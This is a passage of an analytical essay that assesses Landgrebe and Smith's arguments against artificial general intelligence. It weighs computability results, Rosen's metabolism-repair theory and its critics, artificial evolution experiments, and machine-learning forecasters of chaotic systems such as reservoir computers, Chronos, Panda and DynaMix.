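The example also raises a problem for the definition of a logic system as one whose behaviour people can predict from equations and logic. If running the Game of Life step by step counts as predicting it, running a simulated brain would count as predicting that brain. Otherwise, some programs are unpredictable in the way that complex systems are. Simon argues that if an "adequate and synoptic" model must predict a system's behaviour without running every step, this might rule out all models of complex systems, but it would allow programs to be complex systems themselves.

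### Uncomputable solutions and the no-free-lunch theorem

Mathematicians have proved that some questions about physical equations are uncomputable. Simon suggests that the book builds on results of this kind by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. In 1981 they constructed a starting state for the wave equation, which describes how sound travels. A computer can calculate this starting state to any precision, but no computer can do the same for the resulting wave. A number is uncomputable if no program can keep producing its digits indefinitely. An example is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever.

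The result holds only if the starting wave is extremely jagged. If a computer can also calculate the slopes of that wave, it can calculate the solution. The result also concerns unlimited precision, whereas no ear or instrument registers more than a few digits of a sound. Simon expects some adequate models of complex systems to be uncomputable, but doubts that a modeller would ever need to settle the undecidable questions. To apply the wave theorem to intelligence, someone would have to show that thinking depends on an uncomputable quantity, and the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

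Landgrebe and Smith report the AI researcher François Chollet's view that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a problem-solving algorithm can be understood only in relation to a specific problem. They describe his outlook as close to their own. David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem for machine learning in 1996. It generalises the case of the learner who knew only numbers below 100 and had to label 150. Two rules fitted the training data, and averaged over both, any way of guessing is right half the time. The theorem extends this result to all learning methods and all possible rules.

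The average gives every rule equal weight, however patternless. There are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white pictures of ten pixels by ten, and almost every way of sorting them into two groups is random. The world people live in has patterns, and the definition of AGI requires a machine to cope only with that world. Averaged over all possible rules, a human brain would also do no better than a coin toss. Erik Hoel, then at Columbia University, argued in 2017 that superintelligence would be a free lunch and so cannot exist, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a website on the history of AI. He thinks that organisms gain some abilities by losing others. That may be true of evolution, but the theorem does not imply it for the small set of problems that people face.

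### From existence to construction

Some existence proofs also provide a way to find the thing they prove exists. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime number, so anyone who tests one number after another will eventually find one. In principle, the universal approximation theorem allows a similar search through possible networks, which would eventually reach a good one. But recognising it would require comparing it with f over the whole domain, and nobody has f for human behaviour. Developers have only records of what some people did in some situations. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) makes the general point that a proof that a network exists need not provide an algorithm for computing it, even if the network comes close to minimising the error that training is meant to reduce.

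The lack of such an algorithm does not show that a task is impossible, because the algorithm would have to be guaranteed to work for every function of a certain kind, while engineers need to succeed with only one. For example, developers trained translation networks without any theorem that training would work, then tested them on sentences not used in training to see how well it had worked.

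## Arguments from theoretical biology

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen denied that a computer can simulate every physical system. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that a living organism must have at least one model that no computer can run. Landgrebe and Smith point to the difficulty of obtaining a model of the brain, whereas Rosen's argument is about how organisms are organised. If he is right, even complete measurements of an organism would not be enough to simulate it fully on a computer.

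### Rosen's metabolism-repair system

Rosen started from the fact that organisms make their own parts. A mechanic replaces a car's worn parts, but a cell has to replace its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, and whatever replaces them wears out too. Rosen described this arrangement as an (M,R)-system, short for metabolism and repair. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues reconstruct it step by step in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure* (2006).

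An enzyme takes in some molecules and turns out others, so Rosen treated it as a mathematical function. If we combine all the reactions in a cell, its metabolism becomes one large function f that turns raw materials A into products B:

B = f(A).

The enzymes in f wear out, so the cell needs a second function, Φ, which uses the products to rebuild f. Rosen called it repair:

f = Φ(B).

Repair wears out as well. Rosen added a third function, β, which makes Φ from f, and called it replication, although it has nothing to do with having offspring. Now β needs a maker, and the series threatens to go on forever. Rosen ended it by arguing that the products B can do the work of β:

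Φ = B(f).

The system now produces all of its own functions, since f makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ makes f. Only the raw materials come from outside. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a thing, as opposed to the material it consists of. He called a system that produces all its own efficient causes "closed to efficient causation" and took this closure to be the defining property of life.

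Letelier and colleagues complain that Rosen never gave an example, so they supply two. The first is a tiny metabolism in which s and t combine into st, s and u into su, and st and u into stu. If stu catalyzes the first two reactions and su the third, the network makes all its own catalysts. But Rosen also required the metabolism to determine its own repair uniquely, and this one does not, because two other choices of catalysts would work equally well.

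Their second example, which uses arithmetic on a 12-hour clock where 8 + 7 = 3, passes. Suppose the metabolism multiplies its input by 7. An input of 5 gives 35, which is 11 on the clock. Repair must recover the 7 by multiplying this product by some k, and only k = 5 works, because 11 × 5 = 55, which is 7 on the clock. If the metabolism multiplies by 2 instead, the product is 10, and both k = 5 and k = 11 lead back to 2. Letelier and colleagues conclude that closure is possible only if the system allows far fewer metabolisms than Rosen assumed. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) avoids Rosen's complicated derivation of the replication step by taking the step as a postulate about organisms.

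Few biologists would deny that organisms make their own catalysts. The dispute, according to *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010), is about Rosen's further conclusion that an organism cannot have simulable models.

### From closure to a model no computer can run

Rosen reached this conclusion by contradiction. He called a system a mechanism if a computer can simulate all its models, and he argued that a mechanism is no more than the sum of its separable parts. He then supposed that a closed system was a mechanism and tried to take it apart. In the version of the system he used for the proof, f turns A into B and also turns B into Φ.

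*A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006) sets out the two cases Rosen considered. In the first, one part of f does one job and a second part does the other. Φ must then make both parts, so it needs two parts of its own, and at least one of these is not made by anything in the system. Adding a part to make it creates another part that must itself be made, so the system never closes. In the second case, a single part of f does both jobs. Rosen ruled this out because he held that each function of a machine has its own organ. He concluded that a closed system cannot be a mechanism.

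Rosen's former student A. H. Louie defended this reasoning in *A Living System Must Have Noncomputable Models* (2007). On his account, analysing a mechanism as a whole gives the same models as assembling its parts, and a mechanism cannot contain a closed loop of efficient causes. An organism does contain such a loop, so it is not a mechanism and at least one of its models is not computable.

Under the theorem, an organism has "at least one" model that no computer can run, but a cell could also have computable models that predict its growth very well. Louie himself insisted that Rosen had called life noncomputable but had not called artificial life impossible. To derive a limit on machine intelligence from the theorem, someone would have to show that intelligent behaviour depends on what the computable models of an organism leave out.

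### The gap that Chu and Ho found

Chu and Ho object to how Rosen dismissed the second case. They imagine a machine running on a grid of cells, as in the Game of Life, beside a second grid of the same kind whose cells are all off. One cell in the first grid helps carry out the machine's function. If the machine runs on the second grid instead, that cell no longer has this function. Whether a part performs a function therefore depends on the rest of the system.

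If this is right, ordinary machines also fail Rosen's requirement, so failing it does not distinguish organisms from machines. Everyday computers also suggest that the second case is harmless, since in many simple processors the same circuit adds a user's numbers and calculates which memory address to use next.

Louie called this criticism "null and void". He said that Chu and Ho had defined a mechanism wrongly, because Rosen had said only that the two kinds of model match in every mechanism, not that every system in which they match is a mechanism. He also objected that no counterexample can overturn a mathematical proof. In *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, Chu and Ho (2007) replied that their argument uses only the half of the definition that Louie accepts. They added that they had examined one of Rosen's own examples of a machine, and that a correct counterexample would show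 that a supposed proof was faulty. They admit that their argument is not a formal proof, but they do not need one, because Rosen's proof is incomplete until someone shows why one part of a machine cannot have two functions.

### A program that satisfies Rosen's equations

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, challenged the conclusion directly by solving the three equations in the lambda calculus. This is a notation for functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, and it can express everything a Turing machine can compute. It suits Rosen's system because one expression can serve as a function, an input or an output. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

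f = Φ(B) = [B(f)](B) = [f(A)(f)](f(A)).

So f appears in its own definition, which is common in programming. A programmer can define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, with 1 as the factorial of 0, and a computer will work out that the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The lambda calculus has a general tool for such definitions, an operator Y that satisfies Y(G) = G(Y(G)) for every G. If we set

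G(x) = [x(A)(x)](x(A)),

then f = Y(G) solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from f. In effect, one program writes a second, which writes a third, which writes the first.

Mossio and colleagues offer this solution only as proof that a computable closed system exists. They say it has little biological interest and invite biologists to write more realistic versions. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) reports a computer implementation of a simple (M,R)-system. Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *(M,R) as X-machine*, recast Rosen's system as an abstract machine with a set of states and a memory.

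Part of the disagreement comes from Rosen's definitions. He called a function simulable only if a Turing machine can calculate it and then stop, but three programs that keep rewriting one another never stop. Mossio and colleagues accept that his proof may be correct if he meant only computations that finish. That restriction would exclude much of what computers do, since an operating system is also meant to run until someone switches it off.

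Rosen also distinguished a simulation from a model, which in his strict sense must have the same pattern of efficient causes as the original. In a computer, the hardware is the only efficient cause, and no program builds the processor it runs on. Mossio and colleagues accept that life is "definitely not computable" in this sense. But this sense is irrelevant to Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which requires a model to predict behaviour. A program that correctly predicted everything a cell would do would meet their requirement without being a model in Rosen's sense.

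### Answers from Rosen's defenders

Rosen's defenders answered that closure is impredicative. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Rosen wrote in a later book that no algorithm can build anything impredicative. Louie and his colleague Stephen Kercel argued in 2007 that impredicativity is a strength of Rosen's models, because it lets people reason about ambiguous processes. They wrote that computation allows no ambiguity, so people can learn nothing about the key properties of these processes from computer imitations.

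Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative. They add that impredicative systems can be computable, citing System F, an impredicative theory on which computer scientists have based programming languages. Two of Rosen's defenders, the cognitive scientists Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, had already dropped the argument from impredicativity. In 2006 they claimed that closed systems are not computable because they are impredicative, but in 2008 they wrote that there is no necessary connection between impredicativity and computability.

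Others still defend the argument. *Relational biology and Church's thesis* (2020) concludes that the existence of living systems makes Church's thesis false as a claim about the physical world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) credits Louie with completing Rosen's proofs and stresses that closure is all or nothing, so nobody can reach it by adding mechanical parts one at a time. But programs can have all-or-nothing properties too, since three programs either write one another in a closed loop or do not.

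*Closing the Loop* (2024) defends Rosen more cautiously. It points out that critics have often misunderstood him and that *Life Itself* never uses the word "computable". It interprets him as arguing that sequential models of computation, which do one thing at a time, cannot capture self-reference. This claim is narrower than one about all computers, although a sequential computer can imitate several machines working in parallel by giving each a turn.

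Another way out of the circle is to include time, which Rosen left out of his diagrams because he wanted to show what stays the same while an organism lives. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes Tomasz Korbak's interpretation, which turns the circle into a sequence of steps in time. Existing enzymes make products that later help to make new enzymes. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so a computer can carry them out in order. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that time is more than a convenient addition, because self-referential organisation already implies that something unfolds in time.

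### Possibilities that nobody can list

Longo, who helped to show that closure is computable, has a different reason for doubting that mathematics can capture life. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), he, Maël Montévil and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman compare evolution with physics. A physicist first fixes the state space, and the laws and the starting state determine the path through it. The three argue that the relevant variables in evolution are organisms and the functions of their parts, which keep changing. They conclude that nobody can specify the state space in advance, so no law can determine the path.

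Kauffman often illustrates this with the swim bladder, which lets a fish control its depth and which evolved from the lungs of early fish. A complete description of those lungs would not have included "depth control" among their functions. Swim bladders also gave bacteria a new place to live. The three authors call this enablement, because swim bladders made it possible for new bacteria to evolve there but did not cause any particular one to do so.

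This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have predicted swim bladders. The designers of an intelligent machine have an easier task, because they do not need to foresee every situation if the machine can deal with new ones as they arise.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that AI cannot find new affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object offers a creature with a goal. An engine block, for example, is made for an engine, but it can also serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack a coconut. No list of an object's uses is complete, and one cannot deduce the next use from the earlier ones. An algorithm, they argue, can only work with the possibilities its programmers have already defined.

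The argument succeeds against a robot that can only deduce an object's uses from the properties listed in its database. Suppose such a robot needs to open a coconut, and its database describes an engine block as "heavy" and "metal". The robot might deduce that the block would hold down paper, but it could not deduce that a corner of the block would break the shell, because the database doesn't mention corners.

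If the robot also had a camera and a program that simulates collisions, it could try the block at thousands of angles. A force on one square millimetre exerts 10,000 times the pressure of the same force spread over 100 square centimetres. The search would therefore favour the corners, although nobody had listed "coconut opener" as a use or "corner" as a property. Roli and colleagues could answer that the programmers still defined the angles and the goal. But a fixed set of possible movements can still contain uses that nobody has thought of, and people are also limited to the movements that a fixed set of muscles allows.

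An experiment by OpenAI in 2019 produced uses of this kind. Researchers trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Later the seekers discovered they could ride on top of a moving box, which the researchers had not expected the simulation to allow. Unlike the parrot that opens an unfamiliar fruit without trial and error, the players needed many millions of games. Even so, the experiment counts against the claim that an algorithm can find only the uses its programmers had in mind.

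Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They distinguish a small world, in which someone has already defined the problem, from the large world in which organisms live. They argue that before an organism can follow any rule, it must pick out what matters from countless things that do not. If it used another rule to do this, it would first have to decide which rule was relevant. They think organisms avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them. Computers do not maintain themselves in this way, so on this view relevance cannot be computed.

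The argument identifies a real difference between organisms and present computers, whose goals come from people. But a process can select what is relevant without first choosing a rule for doing so. Evolution has shaped a frog's nervous system to respond to small moving objects, and training shapes a network in a similar way. A language model told that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big can work out that "it" means the trophy. The model would still have this ability even if, as Jaeger and colleagues could say, it took its sense of relevance from human writing. A machine might lack any stake in its own survival and still cope as well as people do, which is all that Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI requires.

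### Evolving a machine instead of designing one

Engineers who cannot design intelligence might instead let it evolve. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2021 that evolution was unplanned and worked through an immense series of chance events. They wrote that engineers don't know how to build the drive to survive that all organisms have, or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They added that evolution is more complex than the intelligent life it produced, so anyone able to emulate evolution would not need to do so to create intelligence.

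This last point assumes that evolving something requires a model of evolution on Earth. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs without such a model, by choosing which animals to breed. This example shows that selection can produce complex behaviour that the breeders could not have designed. It does not show that intelligence can evolve in a computer, because wolves were already intelligent.

Schulz and Hastings, two of the critics to whom Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024, raised a related objection. They argued that the book's idea of a machine is too narrow, and that people could create artefacts with the potential to evolve. Landgrebe and Smith answered that any machine, including one not yet invented, is a logic system, because engineers build it from a model with a fixed state space. This reply is a matter of definition if everything people build counts as a logic system whatever it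 goes on to do, because no experiment could then produce an evolving machine.

In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that no mathematical model exists for the friction that slows a car's tyres, to show that engineers can test a machine without mathematics. But in 2021 they had written that every device that does its job has, or could have, a model accurate almost to the limits of measurement. If tyres are an exception, engineers can reliably use a process they cannot model, and an evolved program might be another exception.

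Experiments have already produced a limited kind of evolution. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer, Tierra, with copies of an 80-instruction program that could copy itself. The copies contained random errors and competed for space. Parasites that Ray had not designed soon appeared, some only 45 instructions long. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

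A later system, Avida, allowed more careful tests. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing logical operations, with the largest reward for a difficult one called EQU, which checks whether two binary digits are equal. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. Evolution therefore produced a function whose instructions nobody had written, but it depended on the rewards people had chosen for simpler operations.

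In a 2024 experiment that used no rewards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated soup with short random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and split it again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves emerged and took over. This weakens the claim that engineers cannot create anything like the drive to reproduce, since something like it arose without anyone building it in.

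None of these systems has evolved anything close to an animal's intelligence, and artificial evolution tends to stop producing major novelties eventually. In 2006 Chu and Ho wrote that few researchers would call any such system living. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they wrote that there was neither a convincing example of life in a computer nor a hard argument against it. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that nobody knows how to evolve a general intelligence. But the experiments are evidence against their stronger claim that a machine cannot have evolutionary properties at all.

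### How the biologists' claims differ from the book's

Landgrebe and Smith cannot simply add Rosen's theorem to their own case. In 2026 they conceded that a computer might run the equations of a brain if anyone could obtain them. This concession is hard to reconcile with the view that living systems refute Church's thesis as a physical claim. Rosen and Louie argue that some models of an organism cannot be computed, while Landgrebe and Smith argue that people will never obtain the models they would need.

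The two claims therefore depend on different evidence. A gap in the proof, or a program that is closed in the relevant sense, is enough to refute Rosen's argument, however badly AI performs. Neither would count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim, because a program that solves three abstract equations is not a model of a brain. Mossio and colleagues reach a position close to Landgrebe and Smith's. They suspect that a full model of life may not be computable after all, because of the turbulent fluid inside cells, chaos and the abrupt changes that physicists study at critical points, but they acknowledge that they have no fully formal argument for this.

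The argument about unlistable possibilities is closer to the book's, since it also relies on a changing state space. It is strongest as an objection to predicting which new species or tools will appear. To show that it limits AI, its defenders would need to identify something that people can do with an unfamiliar object but that a trained machine cannot learn to do, even with the same senses and the same chance to experiment.

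## Experiments with learned predictors of chaotic systems

Trained networks pose the main difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Premise B1 says that engineers need a predictive mathematical model before they can emulate a system, yet developers often train programs to reproduce behaviour that nobody can explain. The objection has four steps:

1. To train a program, developers need recorded samples of a system's behaviour and a way to score the program's errors.
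2. They do not need equations for whatever produced the behaviour.
3. If the samples are representative and the training works, the program will behave much as the system does.
4. So the lack of an explicit model does not by itself prevent anyone from reproducing a system's behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith reply, as they did about the spam filter, that a trained network is itself a model, which engineers have obtained implicitly, so B1 still holds. In their 2021 paper they add that training needs representative samples, which complex systems never produce. Samples are useful, they write, only if they come from the exponential family of distributions (which includes the bell curve) or from another distribution that statisticians can reliably estimate. They think a non-ergodic process produces samples of neither kind. Their example is a chatbot trained on recorded conversations, which they expected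 to fail before long in a way that no human speaker would. In 2026 they added that practical skills work below the level of consciousness and so leave no suitable training data.

The first part of this reply weakens B1. If every trained network counts as a model, engineers can satisfy B1 without understanding the system. B2 must then mean that neither theory nor training can produce a good enough model of a complex system. Researchers can test part of that claim on chaotic systems. They generate data from known equations, train a program on the data without giving it the equations, and compare its forecasts with the equations' results.

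### How a reservoir computer learns

One of the simplest learned predictors is the reservoir computer, which two research groups proposed independently in the early 2000s. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, used the following procedure:

1. Build a network of nodes with random connections, A, and random input weights, W. This network is the reservoir, and its connections and input weights never change.
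2. Feed in the recorded data, u, one step at a time. Each node adds up the signals it receives and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The list of node states, r, therefore changes according to r(t + Δt) = tanh[A r(t) + W u(t)]. Since each state depends on the one before, the reservoir retains a trace of recent inputs.
3. Find the output weights, P, that make P r(t) match the data u(t) as closely as possible over the whole recording. At this point r(t) reflects only earlier data, so a good match is a good forecast one step ahead.
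4. Disconnect the data and feed each forecast back in as the next input. The program now runs by itself, according to r(t + Δt) = tanh[A r(t) + W P r(t)].

Only the third step involves learning, and it is ordinary linear regression. Suppose a reservoir had a single node, whose state was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when the recorded variable was 2, 3 and 4. Regression would give that node an output weight of 10. A real reservoir has hundreds or thousands of nodes that respond to the input in different ways, and regression finds the combination of weights that gives the best forecast.

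None of the four steps uses the system's equations. But Pathak and colleagues did use a little prior knowledge when predicting one of Lorenz's variables. They squared the states of half the nodes, a choice they linked to a symmetry in his equations.

### Weather and climate in the laboratory

Pathak and colleagues trained a 300-node reservoir on 5,000 measurements of Lorenz's system, covering about 90 Lyapunov times. Its forecast then followed the true path for about 7 time units, or roughly six Lyapunov times. The horizon formula gives about the same forecast length for someone who has the exact equations but a starting measurement that is off by 0.002, if the largest error they can accept is 1.

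After that, the forecast diverged from the true path, but the reservoir still behaved like Lorenz's system. The researchers ran it for 1,000 time units and plotted each peak of z against the next. The points fell on the same narrow curve as those of the real system. The reservoir's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.90, compared with a true value of 0.91. Researchers in this field call such long-run statistics a system's "climate" and its exact path the "weather".

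In his review, Simon distinguishes token-level emulation, which reproduces what one particular system will do, from type-level emulation, which produces a system that behaves as members of its kind do. The reservoir achieved token-level emulation for six Lyapunov times and type-level emulation for as long as anyone checked. Simon argues that an AGI requires only type-level emulation.

Neither success was guaranteed. A reservoir with stronger internal connections but otherwise identical settings also forecast accurately at first, then settled into a repeating cycle, with an exponent of 0.01. A program can therefore predict the next few moments well and still get the system's long-run behavior wrong. Pathak and colleagues found that such failures were usually easy to see, and suggested comparing the program's long-run statistics with those of the training data.

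They also tried a harder system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models a flickering flame front. In their version, the system settles into a set of states with about 15 dimensions, compared with about two for Lorenz's. A reservoir of 9,000 nodes, trained on about 1,600 Lyapunov times of data, forecast the front for about five Lyapunov times. It then reproduced the strength of each frequency in the original signal. On a closely related equation, the estimates of the positive Lyapunov exponents stayed accurate even when the researchers added random noise a fifth as strong as the signal. In *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data* (2018), Pathak and colleagues divided a much longer front among many small reservoirs, each responsible for one stretch, and extended the forecast to about eight Lyapunov times.

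These experiments refute the claim that chaos, or not knowing a system's equations, is enough to stop a machine from reproducing the system. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a simulated flame runs on a computer and is therefore only a logic system, as they said of the Game of Life. But the simulated flame is chaotic, and in 2024 they wrote that logic systems have none of the seven properties of complex systems, one of which is chaos.

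The flame experiment is also relevant to ergodicity. In the basic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the sum of the variable along the whole front never changes, so a run that starts with one total can never reach a state with another. The system as a whole is therefore not ergodic. Pathak and colleagues trained the reservoir on a single run, and they attribute one of its errors to the lack of training data from other totals. The reservoir still forecast its own run well, which is consistent with Shalizi and Kontorovich's theorem about learning from a single run.

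### Forecasting unfamiliar systems

A reservoir trained on Lorenz's system can forecast only that system. Since 2024 researchers have tested programs that train once on many kinds of data and then forecast a system absent from that data. In this method, called zero-shot forecasting, the user supplies a short record (the context) of the new system, and the program continues it without changing its parameters.

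Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos, a forecaster from Amazon that treats a series of numbers much as a language model treats a text. Its developers had trained it on about 100 billion observations, none of them from chaotic systems of this sort. Zhang and Gilpin gave it 512 points (about 17 Lyapunov times) from each of 135 chaotic systems and had it forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. The larger versions of Chronos typically stayed accurate for up to one Lyapunov time, longer than every program trained specially on the same points except NBEATS.

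One Lyapunov time is much less than the reservoirs achieved, but Chronos had far less data on each system and received only one variable at a time. Its accuracy also varied greatly with the starting point. One forecast of Lorenz's system stayed accurate for more than three Lyapunov times, while another that started elsewhere on the same path was noticeably worse.

To train Panda, a forecaster of chaotic systems, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) created about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems by altering the constants of 129 known ones and coupling them in pairs. They set aside 20 of the original systems, along with all the systems derived from them, and used these to build a test set of 9,300 systems. Panda forecast the test systems more accurately than Chronos and several other general forecasters did. With the total amount of training data held constant, Panda's errors fell when the data came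 from more systems, even though each system contributed less.

Without further training, Panda also forecast real measurements of a double pendulum, a network of electronic circuits and the changing posture of a crawling worm better than a version of Chronos that the researchers had retrained on their artificial systems. By Landgrebe and Smith's account, the worm is a complex system because it is a living organism. However, the forecasts were short, and a worm crawling on a gel has little to adapt to.

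*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a network of only about 10,000 parameters, trained on 34 systems with a method that favours correct long-run behaviour. On 54 other systems, DynaMix reproduced the long-term statistics better than Chronos, Panda and the other forecasting models tested, and its short-term forecasts were about as good as the best of theirs.

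A program can reproduce the statistics of a signal without accurately predicting its course, as DynaMix did with recordings of electrical activity from a human brain. Its average error was 1.07, hardly better than the 1.10 of Chronos, so neither could predict much of what the signal would do next. But on a measure of how far the output's distribution departs from that of the real signal, DynaMix scored 0.79 and the next best program 5.87. Producing a signal that resembles the brain's is still far from matching its intelligence, and a signal with the right statistics may carry none of the brain's information.

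### Forecasting by copying

Some of these results can be explained more simply than by an understanding of dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin noticed that Chronos often found a stretch of the context that resembled the most recent points and copied what had followed it. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns this copying into a separate forecasting method. If a series ends 4, 7, 9, 3, 4, 7, the method forecasts 9 and 3, because those numbers followed 4 and 7 earlier.

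This method has no trained parameters, yet on the 135 chaotic systems it beat every forecaster they compared it with, including Chronos and DynaMix, in both short-term accuracy and long-run statistics. In tests on heartbeats, electronic circuits, a turbulent wake and coupled oscillators, it was the only method in the top three on every measure. They conclude that a forecaster that cannot beat copying "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics".

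In one respect copying is the purest case of the objection to B1, because it reproduces behaviour with no equations and no training. But it also makes good scores less impressive, since a month-long recording of a busy street, played in a loop, would have the right statistics too. Hemmer and Durstewitz make a related complaint about Chronos. Its continuation of Lorenz's system had a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02, close to that of a repeating cycle. They put the true value at 0.87, and DynaMix's continuation had an exponent of 0.96.

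The training objective seems to determine whether a program repeats patterns or behaves chaotically. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a very small forecaster whose behaviour depends on one number, α. The program copies or cycles when α is below 1 and is chaotic when α is above 1. Training it to predict the next step accurately mostly gave values below 1. Training it to match the long-run distribution gave a median of about 1.01, which is in the chaotic range, like the test systems themselves.

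Copying also has a limit that Zhang and Gilpin derive from geometry. The more dimensions a system has, the longer one must wait for it to return close to an earlier state. If the record has length L and the system's states fill d dimensions, the error one step ahead shrinks in proportion to

L^(−1/d).

Halving the error takes a record four times as long for Lorenz's system, where d is about 2, and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as long for the flame front, where d is about 15. Pathak and colleagues trained their reservoir on 80,000 steps, and even the closest match to the present state among them would typically be poor. The reservoir is therefore unlikely to have forecast five Lyapunov times by copying whole states, and it must have learned something about how the front changes.

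The formula also supports part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A brain has so many dimensions that its complete state will never come close to repeating, so no archive of brain recordings would be long enough for a program that only matched whole states. A successful program would have to use regularities in parts of the behaviour, as a spam filter does.

### Regions and laws the training did not cover

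Most of the systems in these experiments have fixed variables and fixed laws. The developers of Panda discarded artificial systems that failed statistical tests of stationarity. Copying past behavior also works only if the future resembles the past. The results so far therefore do not show how the forecasters cope with the sustained distribution shift on which the 2026 argument depends.

In their 2024 study, Zhang and Gilpin measured the effect of one kind of shift by multiplying each series by a steadily shrinking factor, which made its swings smaller and smaller. Chronos became less accurate as they made the shrinkage stronger. Its errors on recordings of a real double pendulum, which slowly loses energy, grew in much the same way as on the stationary systems. Zhang and Gilpin add that programs such as NBEATS, which can represent a trend directly, have an advantage when a series changes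 in such a regular way. The effect of a shift therefore depends on whether it follows a pattern that the program can detect.

Sudden changes are harder to predict. Hemmer and Durstewitz acknowledge that tipping points and changing statistics cause "severe difficulties" for DynaMix and its rivals. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports a test on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda forecast several cycles accurately but not the long-term outcome, and Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, did worse.

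A theorem explains part of the trouble. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), Göring and colleagues proved that a general-purpose network, without suitable assumptions about the form of the law, cannot in general learn how a system behaves in regions of its state space that the training data never visited. Their concern is with systems that can settle into more than one pattern of behaviour. Consider a ball whose position x changes according to

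dx/dt = x − x³.

If x starts above 0, it settles at 1, and if it starts below 0, it settles at −1. Suppose all the recorded runs start above 0. They never cross 0, so they fit the true law perfectly, but they fit equally well a second law that is the same above 0 and becomes dx/dt = x below it. However many such runs we record, we can't tell from them which law is true. Yet a ball that starts at −0.5 settles at −1 under the true law and moves left forever under the second.

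This is a limit on learning from data alone, and a suitable assumption removes it. If the learner knows that the law is a polynomial with no power higher than x³, four exact measurements of the rate of change on the right are enough to determine the law everywhere. Physicists routinely make such assumptions, and without them a person would do no better than the network.

Training on many systems may supply such assumptions. Hemmer and Durstewitz gave DynaMix a short record of a chemical oscillator that was not among its training systems, then started it from points outside the range of that record. Its predictions correctly moved towards the oscillator's cycle. This does not contradict Göring's theorem, because the network had already learned from the other systems what such laws tend to look like.

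Researchers have also had some success at tipping points. In 2021 Ling-Wei Kong and colleagues gave a reservoir an extra input, the value of the parameter whose slow change was pushing the system towards collapse. After training only on healthy conditions, the reservoir could predict the value at which the system would collapse. In June 2026 Trede, Doll and colleagues, in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, still called prediction beyond the trained conditions "essentially unresolved". They traced earlier failures to three mismatches between the structure of the models and the typical properties of physical systems. After they corrected these, their program accurately forecast behaviour beyond a tipping point without training on any data from beyond it.

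*Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes another method, for systems that respond to outside influences. At every step, the algorithm replaces the program's own guess about the influence with its actual value. This handles a simple form of context dependence, but someone has to supply the future course of the influence, which is often unknown in practice.

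The results since 2024 are evidence against any general claim that learned models must fail when conditions change. They are so far only weak evidence against the claim about new variables, because none of the tests included a system that acquired a new kind of variable partway through, as a child does when she learns to play tag. At a tipping point, only a constant in the equations changes. The chaotic systems tested also follow laws that take a few lines to write down, and nobody knows whether human behaviour has a comparably short description.

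### Is there a model inside the predictor?

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a trained reservoir is a mathematical model. Its equation is known exactly, and Pathak and colleagues calculated its Lyapunov exponents directly from that equation. But the model consists of hundreds of random connections and a table of fitted weights, and nobody could find Lorenz's three equations by inspecting it. This leaves open whether a predictor contains anything closer to the real law.

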